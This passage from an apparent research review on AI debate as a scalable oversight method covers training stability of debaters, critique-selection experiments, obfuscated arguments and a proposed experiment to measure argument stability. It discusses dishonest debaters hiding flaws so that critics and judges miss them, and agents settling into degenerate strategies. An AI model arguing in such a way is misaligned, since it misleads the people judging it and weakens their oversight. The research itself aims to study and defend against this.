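Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles in play by matching versions of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. They found no clear sign of cycles, and Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. This suggests that training stabilized, but perhaps not at an equilibrium, since each version faced only opponents similar to those it had trained with. A stricter test would freeze the final Alice, train a new Bob against her for a long time, and measure how much his win rate rises.

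In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the most successful ones. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. Bob could pick the critique that most damaged each solution, and Alice could then pick the solution that held up best against its chosen critique. This is a small version of the "there is" and "for all" game behind the theorems.

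On the programming and proof questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made Alice less accurate. Adding a critique from Bob fixed this, but using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference.

This may suggest that Bob needs no training, but Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a fixed critic gave no better results than no debate, and concluded that Bob has to learn along with Alice. Both findings could be correct, because choosing among ten critiques is far milder than a full training run, and Alice may need a long time to discover a fixed critic's blind spots. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training Bob might start to matter only once Alice learns to exploit an untrained Bob.

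Guan and Hou appear to have published the only test of training with prover-estimator debate, and their agents settled into degenerate strategies. Nobody appears to have tested that protocol with human judges. The protocol of Li and colleagues appears not to have been tested with either people or language models. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.

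### Looking for obfuscated arguments

To show that an argument is obfuscated, researchers need to know that it is wrong, where its flaw is, and that Bob couldn't have found the flaw with reasonable effort. Most studies record only that the argument is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and rarely whether judges who reject a solution have found its real error.

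Their five datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or marked its errors, so researchers could use the datasets to check whether Bob names the real flaw or invents one. But experts were able to find the marked errors, so these datasets don't isolate the hardest cases. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. No such dataset appears to exist yet.

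One result from Kenton and colleagues looks a little like obfuscation. In a side experiment, they kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to label her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

This pattern would appear if Bob knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't locate the error. It would also appear if the judge were too stubborn or too erratic, which is the explanation Kenton and colleagues suggest. An expert could tell these cases apart by reading the failed debates and checking whether Bob had pointed to the real error.

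### How to measure stability

Nobody appears to have measured ρ for a large set of real arguments. An experiment could do this with a few dozen claims from each of several fields, such as medicine, software, law and mathematics, whose truth experts have already established:

1. A model playing Alice splits each claim into six subclaims and answers them, looking for the most robust split it can find.
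2. People see the claim together with a possible set of answers to the subclaims, and decide whether the claim would then be true. Six subclaims have only 64 combinations of answers, so people can go through all of them. Their majority verdicts form the aggregator.
3. A computer solves the linear program from Li and colleagues' protocol, which gives ρ for that split.
4. Alice splits a randomly chosen subclaim in the same way, until there are three levels.
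5. Other people, who haven't seen the argument, answer the subclaims independently.

Suppose people accept a claim if at least four of its six subclaims are true, and Alice correctly says that all six are. Then ρ is 2, and with three such splits Bob needs about eight runs on average to catch a false claim. If people require all six to be true, he needs 216 runs, one for each final claim.

The researchers should record these quantities:

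| Quantity | What it would show |
|---|---|
| ρ for each split, multiplied over the three levels | Whether debate needs far fewer judgments than the 216 final claims |
| Share of subclaims that Alice answers correctly | Whether an honest Alice could meet the condition for completeness |
| Share of splits where correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim | Whether people can recognize a valid split |
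| People's error rate on each subclaim, and how often their errors coincide | Whether asking more people would help |
| How often people's actual errors change the answer to the claim | Whether real errors are as harmful as the worst case that ρ allows |

In the example with ρ = 2, a 3% error rate on each subclaim would change the answer to the claim about 0.05% of the time if the errors are independent, and 6% of the time in the worst case. The experiment would show where real arguments fall between these two rates.

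Alice should also defend some false claims, to test whether she can get people to accept splits with missing premises. With five people for each combination of answers, three levels take 960 short judgments per claim, not counting the answers to the subclaims. The results would also depend on the model playing Alice, because a high ρ may only mean that she missed a stable argument.
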